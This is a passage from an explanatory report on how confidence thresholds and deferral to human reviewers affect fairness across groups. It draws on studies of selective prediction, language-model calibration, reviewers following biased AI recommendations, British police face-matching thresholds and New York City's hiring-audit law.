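Jones and colleagues explain these results with a quantity they call the margin. Its size is the model's confidence, on a scale where zero means that the model is guessing between two answers. The margin is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold t removes every case whose margin lies between −t and t, which leaves an accuracy of

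P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)]

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right 69% of the time if it answers everything, and 82% of the time with a threshold of 1. For a group with a mean of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%. The model answers 38% of cases in both groups at that threshold, so an audit that compared only coverage would find no difference.

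The researchers proved that this pattern holds for a family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve. For a group with such a distribution, a higher threshold raises accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time and lowers it if the model starts out wrong more than half the time, as it does for blond men in CelebA.

In the lending example, the agent was right about 66% of the small group's applications, but its accuracy for that group still falls because it makes an unusual number of confident errors. The models were also right more than half the time about the worst-served groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, but the distribution of margins had a long tail of confident errors, and accuracy eventually fell.

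A threshold can also widen the gap between groups while improving results for every group. To test for this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a benchmark that accepted the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, regardless of group. The worst-served groups did worse under the real thresholds than under the benchmark.

They also proved that the benchmark is hard to match, because a model that makes more errors about a group must also give its lowest confidence to a much larger share of that group's cases. Suppose a model is wrong about 30% of one group's cases and 10% of everyone else's. To keep up with the benchmark as the threshold starts to rise, the share of cases at the very lowest confidence must be at least three times as large for the first group as for everyone else.

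### Methods designed to make deferral fairer

One remedy is to reduce the gap in accuracy before setting any threshold. Group-robust training minimises the error in the group where it is highest, rather than the average error as in ordinary training. When Jones and colleagues trained models this way, accuracy became much more similar across groups. Accuracy in the worst-served groups then rose consistently with the threshold, at about the same rate as under the random benchmark, although small shortfalls remained in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs each person's group only during training, but a bank would still have to collect that information for its past applicants.

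Another remedy keeps the model and limits its error rate in each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests such a method on exam questions, with an error limit of 10%. Every group stays within the limit, but the model answers fewer questions from groups where it makes more errors.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, tested learning to defer, introduced earlier as an alternative to a single confidence threshold. It replaces the fixed cost of a review with the reviewer's expected error on the case. If s is 1 when the model defers and 0 when it decides, training minimises the sum over all cases of

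(1 − s) × model's error + s × reviewer's error

Suppose an agent has 75% confidence in its decision on a loan application, and loan officers decide 65% of similar applications correctly. A 90% confidence threshold would send the application to an officer, but a system trained to defer would probably decide it without one. The two approaches would be the same if every reviewer were equally good on every case.

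To make the system fairer, Madras and colleagues added a penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. They tested the system on the COMPAS records, grouping defendants as Black or other, and on health insurance records, grouping patients as over or under 70. They compared it with a system that had the same fairness penalty and a fixed penalty for deferring.

They simulated three kinds of reviewer:

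- An accurate reviewer made fewer errors than the model (24% against 29% on COMPAS, and 16% against 21% on the health records) but ignored fairness. The fixed-cost system did better than models that had to decide every case, and learning to defer gave a better combination of accuracy and fairness than either.
- A biased reviewer had very unequal error rates. The system that had learned to defer sent the two groups to this reviewer at different rates to offset the bias, and also adjusted how often it deferred overall.
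- An inconsistent reviewer had 30% of its decisions reversed for one part of the population, such as younger defendants. Learning to defer sent it more of the cases it handled well. The best combinations were more accurate than the model or the reviewer alone, and the gain did not come at the expense of the least accurate subgroup.

These results show what a system can gain by accounting for its reviewers' weaknesses, but the simulated reviewers were unrealistic because each was another trained model with extra information. On COMPAS, that information was whether the defendant went on to commit a violent crime, which no judge could know in advance. Real officers also change jobs, learn and get tired, so a bank would have to keep measuring their errors.

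### Language models and unequal confidence

Language models can be worse at recognising their own errors for some groups of users. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested this in 16 African languages and English. The main results come from seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which answered exam questions professionally translated from English.

The test measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With confidence taken from token probabilities, this happened 82% of the time in English and 60% in the African languages. Chance would give 50%. Stated confidence did worse, at 71% in English and 54% in the African languages.

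Grimbly then measured the share of questions in the African languages that each model could answer alone without exceeding its error rate on the full set of English questions. The average was 7.6%, with a 95% interval from 5.1% to 10.4%. If each model had given the same answers but been more confident in every correct one than in any wrong one, the average would have been 51%. Low accuracy and poor confidence ranking therefore each account for about half of the lost coverage.

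Recalibration did not help, because it left the order of the answers unchanged. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 43 percentage points to about 5, but the share of questions the models could answer stayed at about 7.5%.

It is unclear whether language itself makes the models' confidence a less reliable guide to whether their answers are right. The models were only half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and their confidence is unreliable on difficult English questions too. On the hardest tenth of English questions, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones only 54% of the time. The gap in reliability almost disappeared when Grimbly compared the African-language results with English questions hard enough to bring accuracy down to the same level. When the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of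 the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause. Translating the questions into English with software closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty. In both families of Qwen models that Grimbly tested, the gap was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 8 billion, because the larger models improved much more in English. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, which may behave differently.

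Language is also only a rough guide to protected groups. The income-prediction study described earlier compared racial groups directly and found that some models gave equally well-off groups different scores. It tested whether scores matched outcomes, but a bank also needs to test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in each group, which the study did not do.

### Reviewers who follow biased recommendations

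Even if an agent defers the right cases, its recommendation can influence the person who reviews them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half of them well paid and half poorly paid. In each round, participants saw five candidates and had four minutes to choose three for an interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard rounds in which a participant wasn't paying attention.

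The four qualified candidates had similar work histories, and all had men's names. Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two from one racial group and one from the other. Participants chose without advice in the first round and saw simulated AI recommendations in the next three. The researchers based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés, and made the severe level as extreme as possible.

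The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates than others, based on 1,526 rounds.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates: well-paid jobs | Participants favouring White candidates: poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | About 75% | 75% | 70% |
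| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices showed no statistically significant difference from them. Participants resisted severely biased recommendations slightly, but still followed them most of the time.

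Some participants said that the recommendations were unimportant to their decisions, but this scepticism did not reliably protect them from bias. Their choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes about who does well-paid and poorly paid work, and by 49 points when equally severe bias ran against those stereotypes. These reviewers may have noticed only the kind of bias they already knew about.

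Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they screened the résumés. This appeared to make their choices less stereotypical, by about 13 points in some comparisons, but no individual comparison was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for relying on bias training.

The experiment probably overstates how often a loan officer would follow a bad recommendation. Participants had little time, and because the candidates were about equally good, following the AI did not make their choices worse. An officer who can see that an applicant is creditworthy has a reason to disagree. But the cases an agent defers are often close ones, where a reviewer has the least basis for a decision besides the recommendation. The recommendations also included no confidence level, so the study cannot show whether a warning would have made people more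 careful.

### Showing reviewers several possible answers

A model can signal doubt by offering a list of possible answers instead of a single recommendation. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this with 600 people and found that the lists helped some groups more than others. Each person answered 50 questions in one of three tasks: identifying someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, identifying it from a written biography, or identifying a speaker's emotion from a recording.

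Some participants worked without help. Others saw lists of possible answers built to include the right one about 90% of the time overall. A third set saw lists with equalised coverage, which included the right answer equally often in each group. The lists were longer when the model was less certain.

The researchers measured how much the lists improved the odds of a right answer for each group, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

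| Task | Groups compared | Ratio with standard lists | Ratio with equalised lists | Gap in average list length: standard, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75, 3.16 |
| Occupation from biography | Sex | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03, 0.43 |
| Emotion from recording | Sex | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07, 0.71 |

Equalising how often the lists included the right answer for each group made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. To include the right answer more often for a harder group, a model has to add options, and long lists help people less. For easier groups it can remove options, which makes the lists more useful. In the photograph task, equalised lists raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people. If participants had started at 60% accuracy for both, they would have ended at about 67% and 58%.

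The fall for older people was not statistically significant, and several other estimates for individual groups were also uncertain. The results pointed the same way in three tasks, which makes the overall finding more convincing. A fourth method fixed the average length of the lists across all cases. It produced smaller gaps than equalised lists did for photographs and recordings, but about the same gap for biographies. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the lists about equally long in every group.

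With equalised coverage, the lending agent would probably produce more lists containing both "approve" and "refuse" for group B. Officers learn from such a list only that the agent is unsure, so they would get useful advice mainly about group A.

### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

After an agent defers a case, the bank can hide the agent's prediction from the officer, which Sargeant and colleagues call selective abstention, or show it with a warning, which they call selective friction. Their warning is a yellow flag that marks the prediction as uncertain.

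Withholding the prediction prevents the officer from copying the agent's answer, but it also discards information. An uncertain prediction can still be better than none, especially if the officer would otherwise rely on a stereotype. The officer may also infer something from the deferral itself. If most deferred cases come from group B, officers could start to treat deferral as a bad sign.

A warning keeps the information but relies on the officer to use it well. If the agent leans towards refusing a creditworthy applicant, an officer who ignores the warning will repeat the error, while one who takes it seriously may look again and approve the loan. If the agent instead leans towards approval, the warning could give a prejudiced officer a reason to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues consider this last case the most troubling, because the applicant would have done better without the review. They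 add that officers may stop noticing warnings that appear too often.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court adopted a similar design in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required five written warnings with each report, including one about possible racial disparities. According to a legal commentary cited by Sargeant and colleagues, the warnings are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, partly because judges have limited means of evaluating the tool and partly because seeing a number can anchor their judgment.

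They prefer warnings on legal grounds but say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. Their argument rests on legal analysis and earlier research, not on an experiment. Some of that research is discouraging for both designs. They cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most people's overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. A few people outperformed the algorithm, but they are hard to identify in advance.

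Wilson and colleagues' participants did not significantly favour either racial group when they saw no recommendations, which supports withholding a biased model's predictions. Cresswell and colleagues' participants usually did better with the model's lists, which supports showing predictions, but the benefit was unequal. Neither study hid or flagged only the uncertain predictions, so neither compares the two designs directly.

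A bank could run that comparison itself by randomly assigning deferred applications to one design or the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in officers' accuracy from 85% to 90%, it would need about 680 applications per design in each group, with a reliable record of the right decision for each. It should also compare how often officers overrule the agent in each group, and in which direction. Sargeant and colleagues call the effect of flags on these override rates a research priority.

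### When deferral narrows a gap

The earlier example of a large and a small group can show how the agent's errors and the officers' accuracy combine. If the agent decided all 100 of the small group's applications, it would get 34 wrong, including 16 where its confidence is above the threshold. Suppose officers get 90% of the large group's deferred applications right. The table varies their accuracy on the small group's deferred applications and the number of agent errors above the threshold. The agent decides 40 of the small group's applications in every case.

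| Small group's errors above the threshold | Officers' accuracy on its deferred cases | Final accuracy: large group | Final accuracy: small group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | – | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| 16 of 34 | 70% | 95% | 66% | 29 |
| 16 of 34 | 90% | 95% | 78% | 17 |
| 2 of 34 | 70% | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| 2 of 34 | 90% | 95% | 92% | 3 |

Deferral nearly closes the gap only when most of the agent's errors about the small group have low confidence and the officers are good at correcting them. If neither is true, deferral widens the gap, even though the bank's overall accuracy improves. Better officers alone cannot fix the agent's high-confidence errors, because those cases are not deferred to them. With 16 errors above the threshold, the small group's final accuracy could not exceed 84% even if the officers were always right.

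Before relying on deferral to reduce bias, the bank should therefore measure what share of the agent's errors about each group has confidence below the threshold, and whether officers decide the deferred cases more accurately than the agent would have. If too many errors are above the threshold, the bank needs a better model or must stop letting the agent make that kind of decision.

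## Police face matching in Britain: an audit that moved a threshold

Published cases in which an audit changed a threshold are rare, and one of the best documented comes from British policing. In 2024 a government-commissioned test found that the police's national face-matching software produced more false matches for Black people, Asian people and women than for White men. Police chiefs raised the software's threshold but reversed the change a month later because forces complained about getting too few leads.

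### How a search works

The Police National Database (PND), which forces across the UK use to share intelligence, holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer can submit a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a frame from a security camera, and the software compares it with those photographs. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live facial recognition, which checks people as they walk past a camera. *Summary* (2025), from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, puts the number of PND searches at around 25,000 a month.

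The software gives each photograph a facial similarity score and returns the highest-scoring ones above a set threshold. A trained operator examines them and passes any apparent match to an investigator. Official policy treats a match as intelligence, not evidence, and requires officers to find other support for it before they act.

The software therefore never acts alone. Raising its threshold gives police operators fewer photographs to review, whereas raising the lending agent's action threshold gives the bank's loan officers more cases. The police software discards every photograph that scores below the threshold, and nobody checks whether any of them showed the right person.

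### The laboratory's test

Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports the test of this Cognitec software in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from actors' and extras' agencies and the police cadets: 98 Asian, 111 Black, 168 White, and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The photographs included selfies, smartphone and camera pictures, and portraits in the style of custody photographs.

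The laboratory put one portrait of each volunteer into a reference database with about 180,000 real custody photographs, taken in equal numbers from Asian, Black and White men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and counted how often the software found it. It ran another 3,914 with the portrait excluded, so that any photograph that scored above the threshold was a false match.

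With no threshold, the software ranked the right portrait first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns someone, even when the person searched for is not in the database. The table shows how false matches and missed matches changed as the laboratory raised the threshold. A search counts as a false match if it returned at least one wrong person, and as a missed match if the right portrait was not among the top two results above the threshold.

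| Threshold | False matches: White, Asian, Black | Missed matches: White, Asian, Black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6%, 43.7%, 51.0% | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4%, 18.6%, 23.7% | 0.9%, 0.0%, 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04%, 4.0%, 5.5% | 1.3%, 0.6%, 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.0%, 0.2%, 0.6% | 3.1%, 0.8%, 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 8.7%, 2.1%, 13.1% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found almost everyone whose portrait was in the database, but false match rates varied widely between groups. Black women had the highest rate, at 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the disparity moved to missed ones. The software found the right portrait for 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people.

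It also changed which group was worst off. At a threshold of 0.9, Black men had the highest rate of missed matches, 17%, compared with 10% for Black women, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

A false match can make an innocent person a suspect, while a missed match can leave a crime unsolved or a body unidentified. Someone who mainly wants to protect innocent people might therefore prefer the disparity at 0.9 to the one at 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise on these photographs, since false matches were rare in every group and Black and White people had nearly the same rate of missed matches.

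The size of the bias depends on the threshold and on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women's false match rate was almost 100 times White women's, and about 10 percentage points higher. At 0.7, it was only five times as high, but 57 points higher. Some ratios also compare only the most extreme groups. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a ratio of 358 for a leading system, but this compares West African women over 65 with Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

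Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, so the results for Black women depend on 60 faces. The standard error of their 9.9% rate was 2.6 points, which puts the true rate for similar people and photographs between about 5% and 15%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for White women. The gap in missed matches between White and Black people is less certain. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, and the laboratory did not correct for the number of comparisons it ran.

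### Why a similarity score is not a probability

The chance that a match is right depends partly on how often the people police search for are in the database, so a threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for Black women, and 100 of the women are in the database. At the test's error rates for 0.8, the software would find about 99 of the 100 and return a wrong person in 89 of the other 900 searches. Only 53% of the searches that returned a match would include the right person. For White women, the figure would be 99%.

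If half the women were in the database, the figure for Black women would rise to 91%. An operator who sees a score above 0.8 cannot tell which situation applies. The scores are not calibrated within groups either, since the same score implies a different chance of a correct match for Black women than for White women. To correct this, the police would have to link scores to confirmed identities, as a bank links credit scores to repayments.

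A separate threshold for each ethnic group could also even out the false match rates. But the software or an operator would first have to classify the suspect's ethnicity from a picture, which would introduce new errors and might be unlawful.

### Who ends up on the list

A false match directly affects a lookalike in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex, rather than the person in the submitted picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also examined whose photographs the software returned by mistake.

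The analysis first assumed that police searched equally often for each combination of ethnicity and sex. With no threshold, the top wrong candidate was a Black woman in 20% of searches and a White man in 13%. With a threshold of 0.7, two-thirds of searches returned nobody, and these shares fell unequally, to about 13% of all searches for Black women and about 1% for White men.

The laboratory then weighted the searches to match police arrest figures, in which White men make up 69% of these six groups and Black women 1%. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the top wrong candidates and White men 29%. Black women's share of the wrong candidates was nine times their share of people arrested, but well below the 37% found when police searched for every group equally often. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the software's bias.

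If police search for one group more often than its share of offending would justify, innocent people in that group will appear on more lists, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. An audit of the software alone would miss this. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in South Wales, ethnic minority people were 24% of those whom officers selected for face checks in 2025, but about 7% of the population. Those checks use a photograph that an officer takes on the spot, so they are not PND searches, and the figures alone do not show whether officers had good reason for each check.

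### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office provides the software but doesn't issue guidance on its threshold. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates them. The stated aim is to balance fairness against "the operational imperative to find true matches".

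The minister Jones told Parliament, in *Police* (2026), that the laboratory's first findings reached the Home Office in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September and ministers in October. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes what happened next, using internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered the threshold raised to a level at which the bias was much smaller. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

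According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but it also caused a serious loss of effectiveness. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". The police and the Home Office relied on human review as the safeguard against wrong matches. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches.

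Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches also waste police time. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is not very reassuring, because nobody knows how many people police questioned and released after a wrong match.

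Other critics objected to the secrecy. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October, but the Home Office did not publish it until December, 21 months after receiving the first findings. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before it responded. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics, said that meaningful oversight required publishing such research promptly.

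### What the police lost

The dispute depends largely on how many of the lost matches were correct, which the police have not published. Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning a potential match after the threshold was raised. If most of those matches were false, the change mainly spared operators from looking at innocent people, but if most were correct, it made the police miss a great many suspects.

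The laboratory's results support the first reading. If the police moved from 0.8 to 0.9, and the change affected their pictures as it did the test photographs, they would lose only about 7% of the right matches. At most 14 searches in 100 could have found the right person at the higher threshold, so at most about 15 could have done so at the lower one. At least 41 of the original 56 matches would therefore have been false.

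But a blurred frame from a security camera usually resembles a custody photograph less closely than a clear portrait, so correct matches probably score lower in real searches. A threshold of 0.9 might then remove most of them, as the forces' complaints imply. The police could have checked this by counting how many correct photographs scored below the new threshold in past cases where investigators had confirmed the suspect's identity. Without that count, the fall from 56% to 14% shows that operators had less to look at, but not how much useful information they lost.

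The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same photographs, the police are probably using a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

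False matches rise steeply in that range. For Black women, 9.9% of searches produced a false match at 0.8, and 38.5% did at 0.75. The Home Office describes the software as more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". That description is hard to assess without knowing the threshold, because a difference of 0.05 can change the bias greatly.

### The replacement

The Home Office's main response was to buy a different system, from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same 401 people, with nearly the same reference database. Idemia's scores run into the thousands and are not comparable with Cognitec's. Wrong photographs scored at most 3,051 and right ones at least 3,981, so any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 produced no errors for any group.

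Cognitec's scores for matching and non-matching photographs overlapped, so every threshold in the laboratory's results produced some errors, and someone had to decide which kind of error mattered more. Idemia's scores left a gap between the two groups, so a threshold set in that gap avoided both kinds of error on these photographs. Fairness measures stop conflicting in this special case of perfect prediction.

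Idemia's advantage does not depend entirely on that gap. The next table compares the two systems at thresholds that give them similar overall false match rates.

| | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Idemia's errors were much more evenly spread, and the remaining differences at this threshold were not statistically significant. White people had more false matches with Idemia than with Cognitec, because their false match rate with Cognitec was so low.

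Idemia's system can produce disparities at other thresholds. At a threshold of 7,727, far above the error-free range, it found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people. Black women had the most missed matches, unlike in the Cognitec test. At 2,010, below the range, people under 42 had significantly more false matches than older people. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new system had "no statistically significant bias", but the laboratory's results support that only for some thresholds. The Home Office's summary more accurately says that police can use the system at settings without significant differences between groups.

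A test of 401 people can also miss errors, even when its result is perfect. If each of the 60 Black women counts as one case, finding no false matches among them shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of Black women would have one in a similar test. The wide gap between the scores makes a rate near 5% unlikely for photographs of this quality. The laboratory's standard is still lenient, because a system counts as fair if differences between groups are not statistically significant, and a small test is less likely to find a significant difference.

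The laboratory had collected the photographs in 2022 to test a third system, NEC's NeoFace, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. That test, published in 2023, also found that fairness depended on the threshold. In live facial recognition, differences in false matches between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at thresholds of 0.6 or above, but at lower thresholds Black people had more false matches than others.

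Essex Police also paused its live facial recognition deployments after identifying potential problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A pause prevents false matches until someone has investigated the system, but police also lose the correct matches it would have made.

### From the laboratory to real searches

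None of these tests measured a typical PND search. The test photographs were in focus and showed the whole face with the eyes open, at about 200 pixels from eye to eye, but police often search with pictures from doorbells, dashboard cameras or phones. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality, so the police may need a different threshold for poorer pictures. With those pictures, the gap in the Idemia test between scores for right and wrong matches might shrink or disappear.

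The PND is also about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same small and independent chance of a false match, the rate of 0.04% for White people at a threshold of 0.8 would become about 4%. The increase would vary between groups, because most wrong candidates share the ethnicity and sex of the person in the picture. The test database had equal numbers from each group, but if the PND resembles the arrest figures, it has about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test did and more than 400 times as many of White men. The gap in false match rates between these groups could therefore be narrower in real searches than in the test. Measuring it would require a test on the PND itself, with pictures like those the police submit.

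Human review could reduce the harm from false matches, but the laboratory did not test this review. The wrong photographs that pass a high threshold are those the software scores as most similar to the suspect, so an operator may also find them hard to reject. Reviewers may follow a system's suggestions too readily, as they did in the earlier hiring experiment.

### The 2026 inspection and the planned law

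By the time the Home Office published the test, it had already asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, for an inspection that would examine, among other things, whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny, which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. Some also acted on potential matches without enough further checks. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action as a result.

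These findings weaken the argument that human review makes a lower threshold safe. They do not show how often review fails, or whether it fails more often for people from ethnic minorities. The inspectorate also found that officers had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Better pictures would make matches more reliable at any threshold, and this may be the easiest problem to fix.

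According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That total is close to the Home Office's estimate for the PND. The 74% is higher than the 56% in the NPCC's documents. A lower threshold could explain the difference, but so could a change in the mix of pictures or the method of counting. The 74% does not measure how many matches were right. Police did not always record their searches, which would make it harder for a later audit to trace wrong matches or compare them between groups.

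The inspectorate said the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had planned to test the Idemia system in operation early in 2026 and expected to start using it that year. The inspectorate's finding suggests that forces had not finished switching to it when they were examined.

The inspectors also said that legislation had not kept up with the technology and that no comprehensive law governed its use. A week earlier, the government had announced plans for one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use facial recognition. It would also create an independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. The police still choose the threshold for now, but such a body could ask for the evidence missing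 in 2024, including the threshold in use and the number of correct matches that a higher one would lose.

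## What the law requires of audits and allows in thresholds

Few laws require bias audits, and the main American, European and British rules on automated decisions do not set a confidence level above which a system may act alone. These rules limit thresholds indirectly, by restricting how organisations treat different groups and by giving people rights when a machine makes decisions about them. Several of these laws changed during 2026, and some of the new duties have not yet taken effect.

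### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. In an August 2026 review of state and local rules, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe the law as still in effect. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

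The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires the auditor to report each group's selection rate or, for tools that give scores, its scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor must also calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer must post the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants, the source of the data and the number of people whose group is unknown on its website. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still give the group's rate and size.

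Local Law 144 requires audits to report impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. It also doesn't have to measure errors or calibration, so an employer could not use it to set an action threshold.

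The scoring rate can also hide a disparity at the cutoff an employer actually uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. If 550 men and 450 women score above the median, the required audit would report an impact ratio of 0.82, just above four-fifths. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, about 122 will be men and 78 women, a ratio of 0.64, which the audit would not report.

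### What the published audits reveal

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give it. Outsiders can't see how much weight that is. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have audited its tool and withheld the result. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply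 but not those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

The published results may also be unusually favourable. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports the researchers' view that employers were more likely to post good results than bad ones, because an unfavourable audit could attract lawsuits. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination case can cost much more.

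Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The first study found that 96% of reported ratios were above 0.8, and both findings can be true because one audit contains many ratios. A full audit with two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories can contain 23. If 4% of ratios were low and randomly distributed, about 60% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

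Some of the low ratios may be due to chance. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, where some groups are very small, rather than by sex alone, where groups are usually large. The city's rules do not require a margin of error, so a reader often can't tell a real disparity from chance.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, which makes the ratios harder to trust. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The applicants of unknown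 race or sex are unlikely to all belong to one group, but when the researchers assumed that they resembled the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

Some audits had little connection to the employer that published them. The rules allow auditors to pool records from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the publishing employer. Another 16% of the audit reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In at least one case, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the impact ratios did not measure how the tool treats people.

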